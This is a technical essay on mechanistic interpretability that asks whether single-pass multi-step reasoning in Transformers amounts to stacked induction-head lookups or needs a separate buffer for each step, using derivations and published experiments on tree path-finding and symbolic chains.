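# Is multi-step reasoning in Transformers repeated induction-head lookup?

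## The task, the induction head and what "reduces to" could mean

Most current large language models are Transformers, a type of neural network. A Transformer takes text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a vector, sends the vectors through a stack of layers and predicts the next token. One run through the stack is called a forward pass. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out that humans specify how these models learn but not what they learn. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to find out what the models learned by studying their computation.

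The induction head is one of the few mechanisms in Transformers that researchers understand fairly well. It is an attention head, a component that moves information from one token to another. It finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies whatever followed it. This amounts to one step of inference, in which the head predicts that b will follow a because b followed a before. Many problems need more than one step, and Transformers can solve some of them in a single forward pass. Researchers disagree about whether they do so by running the induction head's lookup several times in a row or by a more complex mechanism.

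The smallest case that can separate these possibilities looks like this:

[a][b] … [b][c] … [a]

Each bracket holds one token. The first pair links a to b, the second links b to c, and the a at the end is the query. A hop is one inference step from an item to its partner, so one hop from a leads to b and two hops lead to c. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *The Buffer Mechanism for Multi-Step Information Reasoning in Language Models*, trained small Transformers on sequences of this type, fixing the number of hops in advance. No pair in their test set had occurred in training, so a model had to find the links in the prompt rather than recall them from memory.

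They also gave a wordier version to three commercial models of the time. The prompt contained eight pairs, out of order, and asked for the item four hops from w. Over nine attempts each, GPT-4o gave the right answer twice, GPT-4 once and Claude 3 Opus never. With chain of thought, where a model writes each intermediate result as a new token, all three could solve it. Those models are long out of date and nine attempts are few, but the contrast illustrates how writing down intermediate results changes the task. A model that has written down b has only one hop left, from b to c. In single-pass reasoning, the model reaches the answer without writing intermediate steps. Nothing in the prompt connects a to c except b, so some vector inside the network has to hold b, and the network has to use it to join the two pairs. Much of the dispute is about where that vector is and in what form it holds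 b.

### What an attention head does

The vocabulary here comes mostly from *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). Each token position has a vector, the residual stream, which starts as the token's embedding. Every layer reads this vector and adds its output to it. What a layer adds stays there unless a later layer adds its negative. The vector has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones, while a single head typically works with 64 or 128, so different layers have room to write to different subspaces. Wang and colleagues use "buffer" to mean a subspace that keeps one item separate from the rest in this way.

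Layers contain two kinds of component. Feed-forward networks, also called MLPs, transform the vector at one position. Attention heads carry information between positions, and they have two jobs that the mathematics keeps apart. Writing x_i for the residual stream at position i, a head computes

A_ij = softmax over j of (x_i · W_qk · x_jᵀ / √d_k)

and then adds to position i the sum over j of A_ij · x_j · W_vo.

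The query-key matrix W_qk gives every pair of positions a score. Softmax turns the scores into positive weights that sum to 1, and d_k is the size of the vectors the head compares. So W_qk determines which earlier positions the head attends to, while the value-output matrix W_vo determines how the copied vector is transformed. Elhage and colleagues illustrate this separation with a thought experiment in which a model made only of attention layers is run twice, with the attention weights from the first run frozen for the second. In the second run the output is a linear function of the tokens, because only copying is left.

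An attention head changes the item it copies, though. W_vo projects the vector down to the head's narrower dimension and back up, so an item a that has passed through a head arrives as a·W_vo, while an item that stayed in place is still a.

Language models of this kind use a causal mask, which stops each position from attending to later ones by setting that attention to zero. In the pair [a][b], information can therefore move from a's position to b's but not back. Only the final token can attend to the whole prompt, so it is the natural place to collect the answer, but earlier positions can do part of the computation. When [b][c] comes after [a][b], the positions in the later pair can attend to the earlier pair and link a to c before the query arrives. The parallel account of the k-hop task (the induction task applied k times in a row) depends on this early linking.

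### One hop in two layers

In the derivation of a single hop, a and b stand for both the tokens and their embeddings, and layer numbers start at 0, as in the literature. The prompt is [a][b] … [a], and the right answer is b.

In layer 0, a previous-token head attends from each position to the one before it and copies what it finds there. The position of b started out holding b. It now holds

b + a·W_vo(0),

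where W_vo(0) is the value-output matrix of layer 0. The position now carries both members of the pair, b in plain form and a in transformed form.

In layer 1, a second head compares the final a with every earlier position. Its score for the position of b, leaving out the constant √d_k, is

a · W_qk(1) · (b + a·W_vo(0))ᵀ = a·W_qk(1)·bᵀ + a·[W_qk(1)·W_vo(0)ᵀ]·aᵀ.

The second term determines which position the head favours. Suppose training has brought the product in square brackets close to the identity matrix, which leaves a vector unchanged. The term is then approximately a·aᵀ, the dot product of a with itself. At a position whose predecessor was some other token x, it is approximately a·xᵀ. Embeddings in these models start out as random vectors of length about 1. In 400 dimensions, the width of the model Wang and colleagues analysed, the dot product of such a vector with itself is about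 1, and its dot product with an unrelated one is typically around 0.05 in size. The head therefore favours the position that holds a transformed copy of a. Wang and colleagues call this same-token matching, in which two positions attend to each other because both hold information about the same token.

(Scores of 1 against 0.05 would not be enough by themselves. With twenty candidate positions, softmax would give the right one only about an eighth of the attention. In practice the product has to be a fairly large multiple of the identity.)

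Once the attention has settled on the position of b, the head copies from it, and the final position ends up with

a + b·W_vo(1) + a·W_vo(0)·W_vo(1).

The output weights need only read the middle term, and the model predicts b.

The derivation does not depend on which tokens a and b are. If the matrices align, they do so for every token, including tokens that never appeared in training, because an untrained embedding is still a random vector that matches itself. This is why an induction head counts as an algorithm, unlike a table of frequent word pairs.

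Even for one hop, the circuit for symbolic chains differs a little from the circuit for ordinary text when the prompt is a list of pairs with nothing between them. In [a][b][x][y], a plain previous-token head writes b onto x as well, although x belongs to the next pair. A later search for "the token preceded by b" would then find x as well as c. The first layer therefore has to join tokens only within pairs. In the weights that Wang and colleagues construct by hand, it links each even position to the odd position before it.

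### Where the induction head comes from

Elhage and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic studied Transformers with at most two layers and no feed-forward networks. In one-layer models, they found heads that copy earlier tokens into places where general statistics make them plausible. Such a head can compare only the two tokens themselves, so its attention to an earlier token can't depend on what came before that token. In a two-layer model, a second-layer head can compare the current token with information a first-layer head has moved from an earlier position. Elhage and colleagues call this K-composition because the moved information is in the key, the earlier position's side of the comparison. They tested this account on a sequence of random tokens repeated three times, where knowledge of English doesn't help. The heads still attended to the token that had followed the current token's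 previous occurrence.

Later summaries tend to omit two qualifications in the same work. First, a bug in the group's software had hidden some of the interaction between heads. In the corrected figure, the previous-token head is as important as before, but two of the induction heads also draw on a head that attends to the last several tokens. Second, models whose residual stream contains explicit position information can produce the same behaviour with a different algorithm, which uses arithmetic on positions.

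A few months later, in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) made the much larger claim that induction heads might be the mechanism for most in-context learning in large Transformers. By in-context learning they meant the way a model's predictions improve as it gets further into a text. They had in mind a looser type of head that matches a to something merely similar to a and copies something similar to b. They followed 34 models through training and switched off individual heads more than 50,000 times. In-context learning appeared abruptly, at roughly 2.5 to 5 billion training tokens, and induction heads formed in the same window. When they changed the architecture in a way that shifted the timing of one, the timing of the other shifted with it.

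Olsson and colleagues argue that induction heads account for the majority of in-context learning. They rate their evidence as strong and causal for small attention-only models, but correlational for large models. The evidence also concerns in-context learning in general, so even if a model relies on induction heads to use its context, this does not yet explain how it gets from a to c.

The definition also changed between the two papers. Because weights are hard to analyse in large models, Olsson and colleagues define an induction head by its behaviour, as any head that, on repeated random tokens, makes b more likely after the second a. A head can meet that test through the two-layer circuit derived above or through some other mechanism. The claim that multi-step reasoning "is induction" could therefore mean that the behaviour recurs or that this particular circuit recurs, and evidence for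 one is not necessarily evidence for the other.

### Three claims under one phrase

Wang and colleagues write that multi-step reasoning is "not merely a linear accumulation of multiple induction heads". To know whether they are right, one has to know what the accumulation would have been. At least three claims can hide behind the statement that multi-step reasoning reduces to induction:

- Same operation: every hop is a match between two positions that hold the same token, followed by a copy of that token's partner.
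- Stacking: the hops are independent of each other, so that a working single-step circuit could go into the model again, one layer up, without adjustment.
- Completeness: nothing is needed beyond those hops.

A model can satisfy the claim of same operation and fail the other two, and the algebra of the single hop already shows how.

After one hop, the final position holds a in plain form and b as b·W_vo(1). An exact duplicate of the layer-1 head in layer 2 would match a again and fetch b a second time, because its query-key matrix responds to plain embeddings and the plain embedding at the final position is still a. If W_vo(1) also passed b along in plain form, the duplicate would match both a and b and divide its attention between the two pairs. Neither case retrieves c alone. To reach c, the layer-2 head has to respond to b as layer 1 wrote it and ignore a. That head would still match a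 token and copy its partner, so the claim that the operation is the same holds. But its weights have to fit those of the layer below, so the claim that the circuit can be stacked unaltered is false for such a model.

Completeness can also fail because the model may need something besides the hops to select its output. In ordinary text the best continuation of [a][b] … [b][c] … [a] is b, and an induction head promotes b. After two hops the final position contains traces of a, b and c, and the model has to output c. The output weights might select c by reading the form in which the last layer writes, as they do in Wang and colleagues' hand-built model. Whether that counts as something beyond the hops is partly a matter of definition. A component that erases b after it has been used would be harder to dismiss, and Elhage and colleagues report hints of heads and neurons that clear information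 in this way, though in other settings.

Given this list, the disagreement is narrower than the quotation suggests. Wang and colleagues say that each layer after layer 0 matches a token and copies the next result, so they accept that every hop is the same operation and dispute only the claim about stacking. Finding match-and-copy heads at every hop of some other model would therefore confirm something they already believe.

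### Probing, patching and scrubbing

To decide between these claims, we need to know what information a network holds at a given point and whether the network uses it. Three methods recur in the evidence.

Probing is the oldest of these methods. A researcher trains a small separate classifier to predict some property from a model's internal vectors. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reviews the strengths and faults of this framework. If a probe can recover b from the final position halfway up the stack, then information about b is present there, but the model may not use it. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) reports an experiment on synthetic data in which probes recovered a property well above chance even when that property was random noise, irrelevant to the task the model had learned. This is a particular concern for chains, because a language model with ordinary induction heads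 may well copy b to the final position whenever it sees a again, whether or not it then uses b to find c.

Activation patching intervenes on the model instead of only observing it. The researcher runs the model on one prompt, saves an internal activation, then runs the model on a second prompt and overwrites the corresponding activation with the saved one. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) explain in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that the direction matters. Patching from a prompt where the model succeeds into a corrupted one tests whether the activation is sufficient to restore the behaviour, while patching the other way tests whether it is necessary, and neither result implies the other.

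In a good patching experiment for the two-hop task, the first prompt could contain [a][d] and [d][e], so that its answer is e. The second could contain [a][b], [b][c] and [d][f], so that its answer is c. The experimenter saves the final position's residual stream from the first prompt after some layer and pastes it into the second. An answer of e would mean that the vector already contained the final result. An answer of f would mean that it contained the intermediate item d, and that later layers looked d up in the new prompt. Without the pair [d][f], the two cases could look alike, because an activation from a deep layer reflects everything computed in the layers before it.

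Even then, two limits remain. A patching result holds for the range of prompts tested, and Heimersheim and Nanda warn against generalizing it to the model as a whole. Models also contain backup heads, which take over when the usual ones fail. In one study they cite, the backup compensated for about 70% of the lost effect, so a very important head can appear to matter little.

*Causal Scrubbing*, a 2022 post by Redwood Research, introduced causal scrubbing, a method that tests a whole hypothesis at once. The researcher states which parts of a network carry which information. An algorithm then swaps in activations from other inputs wherever the hypothesis implies that this should make no difference. If the hypothesis is right, the network keeps its performance, so the share of performance it keeps is used to score the hypothesis.

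A companion post, *causal scrubbing results on induction heads*, applied this to the textbook one-hop circuit in a two-layer attention-only model with eight heads per layer. The test text was natural prose, filtered for places where induction tends to help. Feeding the induction heads unrelated text raised the model's loss from 0.160 to 0.213, and a hypothesis's score is the fraction of that gap it recovers. The hypothesis that the copied value comes only from b's token embedding recovered 90%, the hypothesis that the key comes only from the previous-token head recovered 79%, and the hypothesis that the query comes only from the current token's embedding recovered 51%. All three together, which make up the circuit derived above, recovered 35%.

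A looser hypothesis did far better, recovering 86%. It let the match draw on the last three tokens instead of one, let more of layer 0's output through, and treated three layer-0 heads that attend to repeats of the current token as if they attended to the current token itself. Match-and-copy therefore still describes what these heads do, but the matching in a model trained on prose is more elaborate than in the diagrams. Anyone who proposes that induction circuits are stacked has to specify which version they mean. Part of the gap may arise because a model trained on prose must also predict when repetition is likely. A Transformer trained only on symbolic pairs doesn't have to do this, so its matching might well be simpler.

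The percentages should be read with some caution. One member of the Redwood team later commented that he had thought he knew how to interpret them but was "pretty confused". Redwood Research also acknowledges that a false or incomplete hypothesis may pass the test, and that the method cannot separate two features that always occur together in the data. If b led to c in every test sequence, scrubbing could not distinguish a vector that holds b from one that holds c. Experiments on chains avoid this by using new letter pairings in each sequence.

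## The case that chained inference is repeated lookup

The simplest explanation of multi-step reasoning in one forward pass is that the model repeats the induction head's lookup layer by layer. The first layer joins each pair, and every later layer does one match-and-copy. The second layer uses a to fetch b, the third uses b to fetch c, and a fourth could fetch whatever c is paired with. A Transformer with L layers can therefore make L−1 hops.

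This view is plausible because training readily produces the two-layer lookup circuit, and a network with one working lookup needs only another head that reads its output. The view is also easy to refute if it is wrong, because it specifies what each layer should write and sets a hard limit on the length of the chain. It requires the same-operation claim and, in its strongest version, the completeness claim, but not the stacking claim.

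### Finding a path through a tree

The most detailed evidence comes from *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer* (Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues, 2024), which examines the internals of a small model that had to find paths in binary trees. In a binary tree, every node except the root has one parent, and no node has more than two children. Each tree had 16 nodes and 15 edges. The prompt listed the edges as parent-child pairs, then gave the goal, which was always a leaf (a node without children), and then the root. The model had to write out every node on the path from the root to the goal.

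The task tests single-pass reasoning even though the model writes the path one node at a time. The root may have two children, and nothing about either child reveals which one leads to the goal, so the model has to work out the route before it writes the first node. Working backwards from the goal is much easier, because every node has only one parent.

The Transformer had six layers with one attention head each, a residual stream of 128 dimensions and about 1.2 million parameters. Brinkmann and colleagues trained it on 150,000 random trees and report that it got the whole path right on 99.7% of 15,000 trees it had not seen. By their formula, there are about 2 × 10²⁰ labelled trees of this size, so the model can't have reached that score by memorization.

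### Climbing one level per layer

We can follow the algorithm by hand on a small tree with edges 12→9, 3→14, 3→12, 7→5 and 7→3, where the root is 7 and the goal is 9. The path 7→3→12→9 has three edges, and the model must first choose 3 over 5. Brinkmann and colleagues number the layers from 1, so their layer 1 corresponds to layer 0 in the single-hop derivation.

| Layer | What the attention head does | What it adds to the final position |
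|---|---|---|
| 1 | Copies each parent onto its child's position, and the goal onto the final position | 9 |
| 2 | Finds the edge that ends in 9 | 12 |
| 3 | Finds the edge that ends in 12 | 3 |
| 4 | Finds the edge that ends in 3 | 7 |

The chain has now reached the current node, 7, so the correct output is 3, the node it visited just before 7. Node 5 never enters the computation because it isn't on the path up from 9. After the model outputs 3, the next forward pass starts again from the goal and has one fewer edge to climb.

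The evidence for layer 1 comes from probes, each trained on 8,000 examples. Brinkmann and colleagues scored them by F1, which combines missed cases and false alarms and equals 1 for a perfect classifier. At the child's position, a probe for the whole edge scored 0.11 before the first layer and 1.00 after it. At the parent's position it reached only 0.19, as expected with a causal mask. At the positions of the path, the score of a probe for the goal rose from 0.03 to 1.00. The weights of this first head show that it avoids joining tokens across pairs by attending according to position. Each child attends to the parent immediately before it, and every position after the goal attends to the goal.

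Brinkmann and colleagues call the heads that do the climbing deduction heads. An induction head completes [A][B] … [A] with B. A deduction head does the reverse and completes [A][B] … [B] with A. In the notation of the single-hop derivation, and leaving out the feed-forward networks, the child's position after layer 1 holds

B + A·W_vo(1),

and the final position holds, besides its own token, the goal in the form G·W_vo(1). The layer-2 head's score for the child's position includes the term

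G·W_vo(1)·W_qk(2)·Bᵀ,

which training can make large when B is the goal. What the head then brings back includes A·W_vo(1)·W_vo(2), the parent.

An induction head matches the member of the pair that the first layer moved and copies the one that stayed in place, while a deduction head does the reverse. (Brinkmann and colleagues describe the deduction head as using K-composition, as an induction head does, but their formula for layer 2 puts the first layer's output on the query side.) Both heads match a token and fetch its partner, so the operations differ only slightly.

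The obstacle to stacking is also the same as for induction heads. Layer 3 has to respond to the parent, which arrives as A·W_vo(1)·W_vo(2), and ignore the goal, which is still present. Brinkmann and colleagues could not determine from the weights how the later heads do this, because the feed-forward networks between the layers make the weights too hard to analyse. They infer from experiments that each later head uses the output of the one before. Their study does not settle whether every intermediate node needs a separate place in the residual stream, as the buffer account holds.

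### What swapping the heads' outputs showed

If the account is right, the head in layer ℓ writes the node that lies ℓ−1 edges above the goal, and nothing else in its output matters. Brinkmann and colleagues tested this with causal scrubbing. For layer 3, for example, they would run the model on two trees with the same node two edges above the goal, then replace the head's output on one tree with its output on the other. The trees could differ in everything else, including the goal.

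The model kept close to 100% of its performance after the swaps on paths of up to five edges, which is L−1 for this model. This is much stronger evidence than a probe could give, because swapping between trees that share only node 12 would lower performance if the model depended on anything else the head wrote.

The percentage makes the hypothesis look a little better than it should. Zero on this scale is the loss of a model that guesses uniformly among all 35 tokens, about 3.6, so modest damage would hardly change the percentage. Redwood Research measured its 35% for the textbook induction circuit against a much closer baseline, so the two figures aren't directly comparable. Still, it is hard to see how the heads could pass this test on short paths if they were doing something very different from climbing.

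Brinkmann and colleagues also replaced the last few layers with a linear map trained to predict the next node from the residual stream at that depth. They plotted the top prediction after each layer on a tree, and the plots show the climb in progress. They present these plots for four trees, so the result is more an illustration than a test.

Even on a short path, the model has to do more than climb the tree. As in the two-hop case, it has to select its output from the traces at the final position, here 3 from among 9, 12, 3 and 7. It also has to detect when it has reached the root. When the root is four edges above the goal, the heads in layers 2 to 5 do the climbing, and the head in layer 6 no longer acts as a deduction head. In *Interpreting Planning in Transformers*, a short hackathon report on an earlier model of the same design, Sheshadri, Levoso and colleagues (2023) suggested that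 the feed-forward networks detect the arrival at the root. They had seen positions attend to themselves once the climb was complete, which fits the idea but doesn't establish it. No deduction head does the stopping or the selecting, though a defender of repeated lookup can reasonably treat both as secondary to the lookups.

### Paths longer than five edges

A 16-node tree can contain a path of 15 edges. If the model could make only five hops, it should have had trouble with long paths, but its overall accuracy was nearly perfect.

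Part of the explanation is that each node the model writes brings it closer to the goal, so on a path of eight edges only the first three choices are beyond its reach. The model also has few chances to go wrong on long paths. A path of ten edges uses 11 of the 16 nodes, so at most five nodes along it can have a second child.

But Brinkmann and colleagues also found that the model does something else on these paths. When they extended the scrubbing test to them, the hypothesis still described most of what the heads in the first four layers did. The heads in layers 5 and 6 failed the test, and the model made confident mistakes after the swaps, so those last two heads aren't deduction heads over the full range of trees.

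The first addition is a set of parallel chains, in which other positions climb from other nodes while the final position climbs from the goal. Brinkmann and colleagues call these positions register tokens, because the model uses them as working memory. Some are punctuation marks, and others are parents whose information the first layer has already copied elsewhere. Each register starts from its own node, which varies surprisingly little between trees. Position 36, for example, starts from node 6 in most trees, because the first layer's weights match that position to that node. It starts from another node if 6 hasn't appeared yet or is a leaf. The registers do this before the goal appears in the prompt, so much of their computation must go unused.

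In the last layers, the final position attends to the registers and merges their chains with its own. If the final position has climbed from G through C to B, and a register has climbed from B through E to A, the final position can copy the register's result and get from B to A in one layer instead of two.

Two experiments support this. In the first, Brinkmann and colleagues used the attention patterns to infer which chain each register should contain, then trained a probe to recover that chain from the register's activations after layer 4. The probe reached an F1 score of 92.82 out of 100. In the second, they patched activations from other trees into the registers after layer 4, looking only at nodes where the model had to choose between children. The patch had no effect when the goal was up to four edges away, very little effect at five edges, and a significant effect beyond five. The effect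 therefore begins almost exactly where the simple climb runs out, which strongly supports the whole account, including the L−1 limit on the simple part.

How much this damages the repeated-lookup view depends on how merging works. Each register's chain is itself a series of lookups, and the merge could be described as another lookup, in which the final position holds B, finds a register whose chain starts from B and copies that chain. Only the size of the copied item would then be different. However, this description is a guess, because Brinkmann and colleagues didn't identify the circuit that finds the overlap between two chains. Even if it is correct, the rule of one hop per layer no longer holds. Joining finished stretches of a chain is also the basic move in the rival account, in which steps combine in parallel and the necessary depth grows only with the logarithm of the chain's length.

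The second addition is harder to describe as lookup. When the model can't connect the goal to the current node, even with the registers, it falls back on a heuristic that Brinkmann and colleagues call a one-step lookahead. The heads in layers 5 and 6 attend to every edge except those that leave the current node. Each of these edges raises the score of its parent as a possible output and lowers the score of its child. For most nodes with both a parent and children, the two effects roughly cancel. Leaves elsewhere in the tree are only children, so their scores fall. A child of the current node that has children of its own gets the increase without the decrease, so it ends up with a higher score than the others. Each node already on the path also lowers its own score.

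This heuristic is a sensible way to guess, because if the goal is far away, a child that is a leaf must be a dead end. Probes for the current node's children scored 0 after layer 4, 47.88 after layer 5 and 98.20 after layer 6, which places the mechanism in layers 5 and 6, where the deduction heads disappear. But the heuristic doesn't follow a chain, and it would work just as well if the model had never located the goal.

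Brinkmann and colleagues then repeated the scrubbing test without swapping the contributions from child positions and registers to the last two heads, and recovered most of the performance on paths of all lengths. This locates the missing computation in those contributions. It can't confirm that merging and lookahead describe them correctly, because the repeated test didn't cover them.

### The order of the edges and other limits

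One limitation that Brinkmann and colleagues state is that their prompts used different tokens for a node as a parent and as a child, so 12 and →12 were separate items in the vocabulary. A search for the edge that ends in 12 therefore can't land on an edge that begins with 12. It also means that the heads have to match two different tokens rather than a token with itself. The two embeddings start out unrelated, and the network has to learn the pairing for each of the 16 nodes. A circuit that depends on learned pairings wouldn't share an induction head's ability to handle tokens it wasn't trained on.

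Brinkmann and colleagues also limited their analysis to prompts that list the edges in backward order, from the leaves to the root, although the training prompts listed them in random order. They mention preliminary observations that other orders lead to similar mechanisms with different register tokens.

This restriction may matter more than they suggest. In their earlier model, Sheshadri and colleagues saw edges form chains. The child's position in 14→10 attended to the child's position in 7→14, where it could pick up 7, and later layers looked back further still. The causal mask allows this only if 7→14 comes first in the prompt. In a backward list it never does, and they confirmed that the process disappears when the edges are sorted that way. In a shuffled list, two consecutive edges on a path are in the required order half the time. The study's cleanest evidence for one hop per layer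 therefore comes from prompts that rule out one form of parallel work. The earlier model still solved backward lists, so it didn't need the extra chains, but they may well have helped on ordinary prompts.

L−1 is also a poor forecast for other models for a more general reason. A Transformer that only finds paths in trees can use every layer for climbing. A model with many tasks first has to recognize that a prompt calls for a chain, and any layers it uses for that leave fewer for climbing. It might instead start climbing on every prompt and suppress the result when it is irrelevant, but then the circuit would use computation even on prompts that don't need it. Brinkmann and colleagues do not claim that large language models use the same mechanism.

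### Replications and similar circuits

Maltoni and Ferrara (2025) repeated the experiment for *Deductive Logic in Language Models*, starting from the original code and data. Brinkmann and colleagues report accuracy for complete paths, but according to Maltoni and Ferrara, the code measured accuracy for individual tokens, which is an easier standard. The trees also weren't quite random, because the program first built the path to the goal and then attached the remaining nodes in numerical order. Each child of a node off that path therefore had a higher number than its parent, which a model could use as a clue.

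Maltoni and Ferrara removed the clue, counted only complete paths as correct and gave each node a single token. They reached 99.9% accuracy with the same number of layers, heads and trees (150,000), and report confirming the original findings. So the separate tokens were unnecessary, presumably because a node's position in its pair already shows whether it is the parent or the child. They list how the model merges its chains as an open problem.

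They also tested the role of depth. A model with two layers and no feed-forward networks should manage one hop per forward pass. It reached only 54% after 50 passes through the data when trained to write the path from root to leaf, but 99.7% after two when trained to write the same path from leaf to root. In the leaf-to-root version, every new node is a single hop from the one before, so one lookup per forward pass is enough. The small model's lack of feed-forward networks means that depth isn't its only difference from the six-layer model, but the contrast between the two directions doesn't depend on that. *Multi-head Transformers Provably Learn Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning via Gradient Descent* (2025) adds theoretical support, showing that a single layer suffices for the same tree task if the model may write out the backward path first.

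The description "repeated lookup" is literally true when a model writes down its steps, because the same weights run again for every token. Maltoni and Ferrara show this on a separate task, in which a two-layer model with one head per layer had to chain up to five implications such as A→B and B→C. The share of attention on the right token was 99.2% for the head that completed a rule and 99.8% for the step that linked one rule to the next. Within a single forward pass, however, the second hop has to use a different layer's weights, unless the layers share weights.

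*How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?* by Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025) describes a similar circuit in a larger model. They trained a Transformer with 12 layers and 37.8 million parameters on short programs with lines such as b=8, q=b and z=q. The last line asked for the value of one variable, which could be up to four assignments away. The model was right more than 99.9% of the time. To trace the number, they changed it at the start of the chain and patched the outputs of individual heads. Heads in layers 6 and 7 carried it over the first hop, heads in layers 7, 8 and 9 carried it over the second and third, and heads in layer 11 moved it to the final position.

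This looks like one lookup after another, though the arrangement differs from the tree model's. A variable in these programs can refer only to an earlier line, so the causal mask allows the number to move forward through the chain line by line. It can do so before the query appears, and the intermediate results don't accumulate in one vector. One head in layer 8 took part in both the second and the third hop. It can't do both in sequence within a single pass, so it presumably serves the second hop in some programs and the third in others. That would suggest a lookup head isn't necessarily tied to a particular place in the chain.

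The circuit is also only part of what the model does. Early in training, the model had learned to guess the number on the first line, which was often right. Wu and colleagues found that the finished model still used this shortcut. For chains of two to four hops whose answer was on line 1, the first layer moved the number directly to the final position, bypassing the chain. In four-hop programs, they could trace the signal only through the second link. The hops they could trace occupied only four of the model's 12 layers.

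*Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning* (2025) reports that models that look up memorized facts can also proceed layer by layer, but other tasks have produced other algorithms. *Spectral Journey* (2025) describes a model that finds shortest paths by comparing distances between learned embeddings, without climbing step by step. The closest contrast to the tree model is in *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* (2024). Its Transformer also had six layers and one head per layer, but it searched graphs and had no causal mask, so every position could see the whole prompt. The model learned to build up the set of nodes reachable from each node, for all nodes at once.

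## The case that each step needs its own storage

Brinkmann and colleagues showed that each deduction head in their tree model depends on the output of the head below it. They could not say how a head picks out that output at the final position, where the goal and all the earlier results are still present. Wang and colleagues' answer is that each layer writes its result into its own buffer, and the next layer's query-key matrix reads mostly from that buffer.

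On this view, two hops, unlike one, require the second head's weights to fit the place where the first head wrote. The October 2024 text of the preprint describes multi-step reasoning as "not a simple linear combination of single-step reasoning" and denies that a model gets there by simply "stacking" single steps. Taken literally, the remark about linear combination is uncontroversial. Several heads that all start from a will each return b, and adding their outputs gives more of b and none of c, so anyone who believes in repeated lookup also thinks that the hops build on each other. The denial of stacking is the substantive claim, and the algebra of the second hop makes it precise.

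### The second hop

The single-hop derivation ended with three items at the final position:

a + b·W_vo(1) + a·W_vo(0)·W_vo(1).

The answer, c, is in the pair [b][c]. Layer 0 has joined that pair too, so the position of c holds

c + b·W_vo(0).

To score this position, the layer-2 head multiplies the two sums with W_qk(2) between them. Three items times two gives six terms, and only one of them compares b with itself:

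b·[W_vo(1)·W_qk(2)·W_vo(0)ᵀ]·bᵀ.

The b on the left is the intermediate result as layer 1 stored it, and the b on the right is the first member of the pair [b][c] as layer 0 stored it. If the product in square brackets is close to the identity matrix, this term singles out the pair that begins with b, as in the single hop. The head therefore attends to the position of c and adds c·W_vo(2) to the final position, where the output weights can read it.

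Later hops repeat the pattern. For every layer l from 2 upwards, the requirement is

Ker(l) = W_vo(l−1)·W_qk(l)·W_vo(0)ᵀ ≈ I,

where I is the identity matrix and Ker(l) is the kernel of layer l. In layer 1 the factor W_vo(l−1) drops out, because the query a is still in plain form when the first search begins.

The other terms have to stay small, and two of them could do real damage. Consider the position of b in the first pair, which holds b + a·W_vo(0). The layer-2 score for this position includes

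a·W_qk(2)·W_vo(0)ᵀ·aᵀ,

which is the match that layer 1 has already made. If it is large, the head goes back to the first pair and fetches b again. The score also includes

b·W_vo(1)·W_qk(2)·bᵀ,

which compares the stored b with b in plain form. If that is large, the head confuses the pair that ends in b with the pair that begins with b. So the layer-2 head has to respond to b in one form at the final position and in another form at the pair's position, and it has to disregard every other combination.

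An ordinary induction head needs only K-composition. The second hop also uses what Elhage and colleagues call Q-composition, in which the query contains information that an earlier head has moved.

### Why the items do not get mixed up

A position in the middle of the computation holds a sum of several vectors, with nothing to mark where one item ends and the next begins. Wang and colleagues explain how a head can still read a single item with a lemma about random matrices. Suppose that two positions hold

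x = a₁W₁ + a₂W₂ + … + a_nW_n

y = b₁W₁ + b₂W₂ + … + b_nW_n

and that every entry of these vectors and matrices is an independent draw from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1/d_m, where d_m is the width of the residual stream. Then

x·W_iᵀ = a_i + O(√(n/d_m)), for each coordinate, and

x·W_iᵀ·W_j·yᵀ = a_i·b_jᵀ + O(n/√d_m).

This is because the product of such a random matrix and its own transpose has entries close to 1 on the diagonal and small entries elsewhere. Multiplying a vector by W_i and then by W_iᵀ therefore roughly restores it. When the two matrices are different, their product is another random matrix, so an item from a different buffer comes out scrambled.

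The vector that the head reads contains more noise than signal. In 400 dimensions, each coordinate of an embedding is typically about 0.05 in size, while the error with three items is about 0.09 per coordinate. The match still works because it sums over all 400 coordinates, so the signal adds up while most of the noise cancels.

This also means that errors need not build up along the chain. The head uses its noisy reading only to choose a position. If it chooses correctly, it copies the item stored there without the noise in its reading. The next hop then starts from a fresh copy, although the final position holds more items than before.

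How much noise there is in a match depends on n and d_m. The signal is about 1 when the two tokens are the same. Ignoring the constants that the O-notation hides, the error is n/√d_m:

| Items at each position (n) | Width of the residual stream (d_m) | Approximate error in the match |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 400 | 0.15 |
| 8 | 400 | 0.40 |
| 8 | 10,000 | 0.08 |

(The terms in the proof add up to a standard deviation of (n+1)/√d_m, which makes each figure slightly larger.)

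At a width of 400, the right pair stands out clearly with three items but often doesn't with eight. If the errors are roughly normal, an error of 0.40 means that each wrong pair outscores the right one about 4% of the time. With six wrong pairs in the prompt, the head would select a wrong one on about one hop in seven. At a width of 10,000, this would almost never happen.

The buffer account therefore implies that width also limits the number of hops, which the rule of one hop per layer leaves out. Depth allows L−1 hops, but the model also needs enough width to keep the stored items apart. Because the error shrinks only with the square root of the width, twice as many items need four times the width. One could test this by holding the number of layers fixed, varying the width and seeing where long chains begin to fail. The October 2024 text reports no such experiment.

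The lemma's numbers give only a rough sense of scale for trained models, because they describe untrained weights. Training can do better than chance by placing the buffers in subspaces that don't overlap. In the 400-dimensional model that Wang and colleagues trained, each head works in 64 dimensions, so six such subspaces would fit without overlapping. Plain embeddings, which spread over all 400 dimensions, would still overlap with each of them.

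### The trained two-step model

The model had three layers with one attention head each, exactly enough for two hops at one hop per layer. Wang and colleagues trained it on 200,000 sequences of 13 tokens (six pairs and a query). These details and the results below come from the October 2024 text. The group published a later version, *Understanding the Language Model to Solve the Symbolic Multi-Step Reasoning Problem* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), in the Findings of EMNLP, a language-processing conference. Its abstract still describes the mechanism as distinct buffers from which the query-key matrix selectively extracts information.

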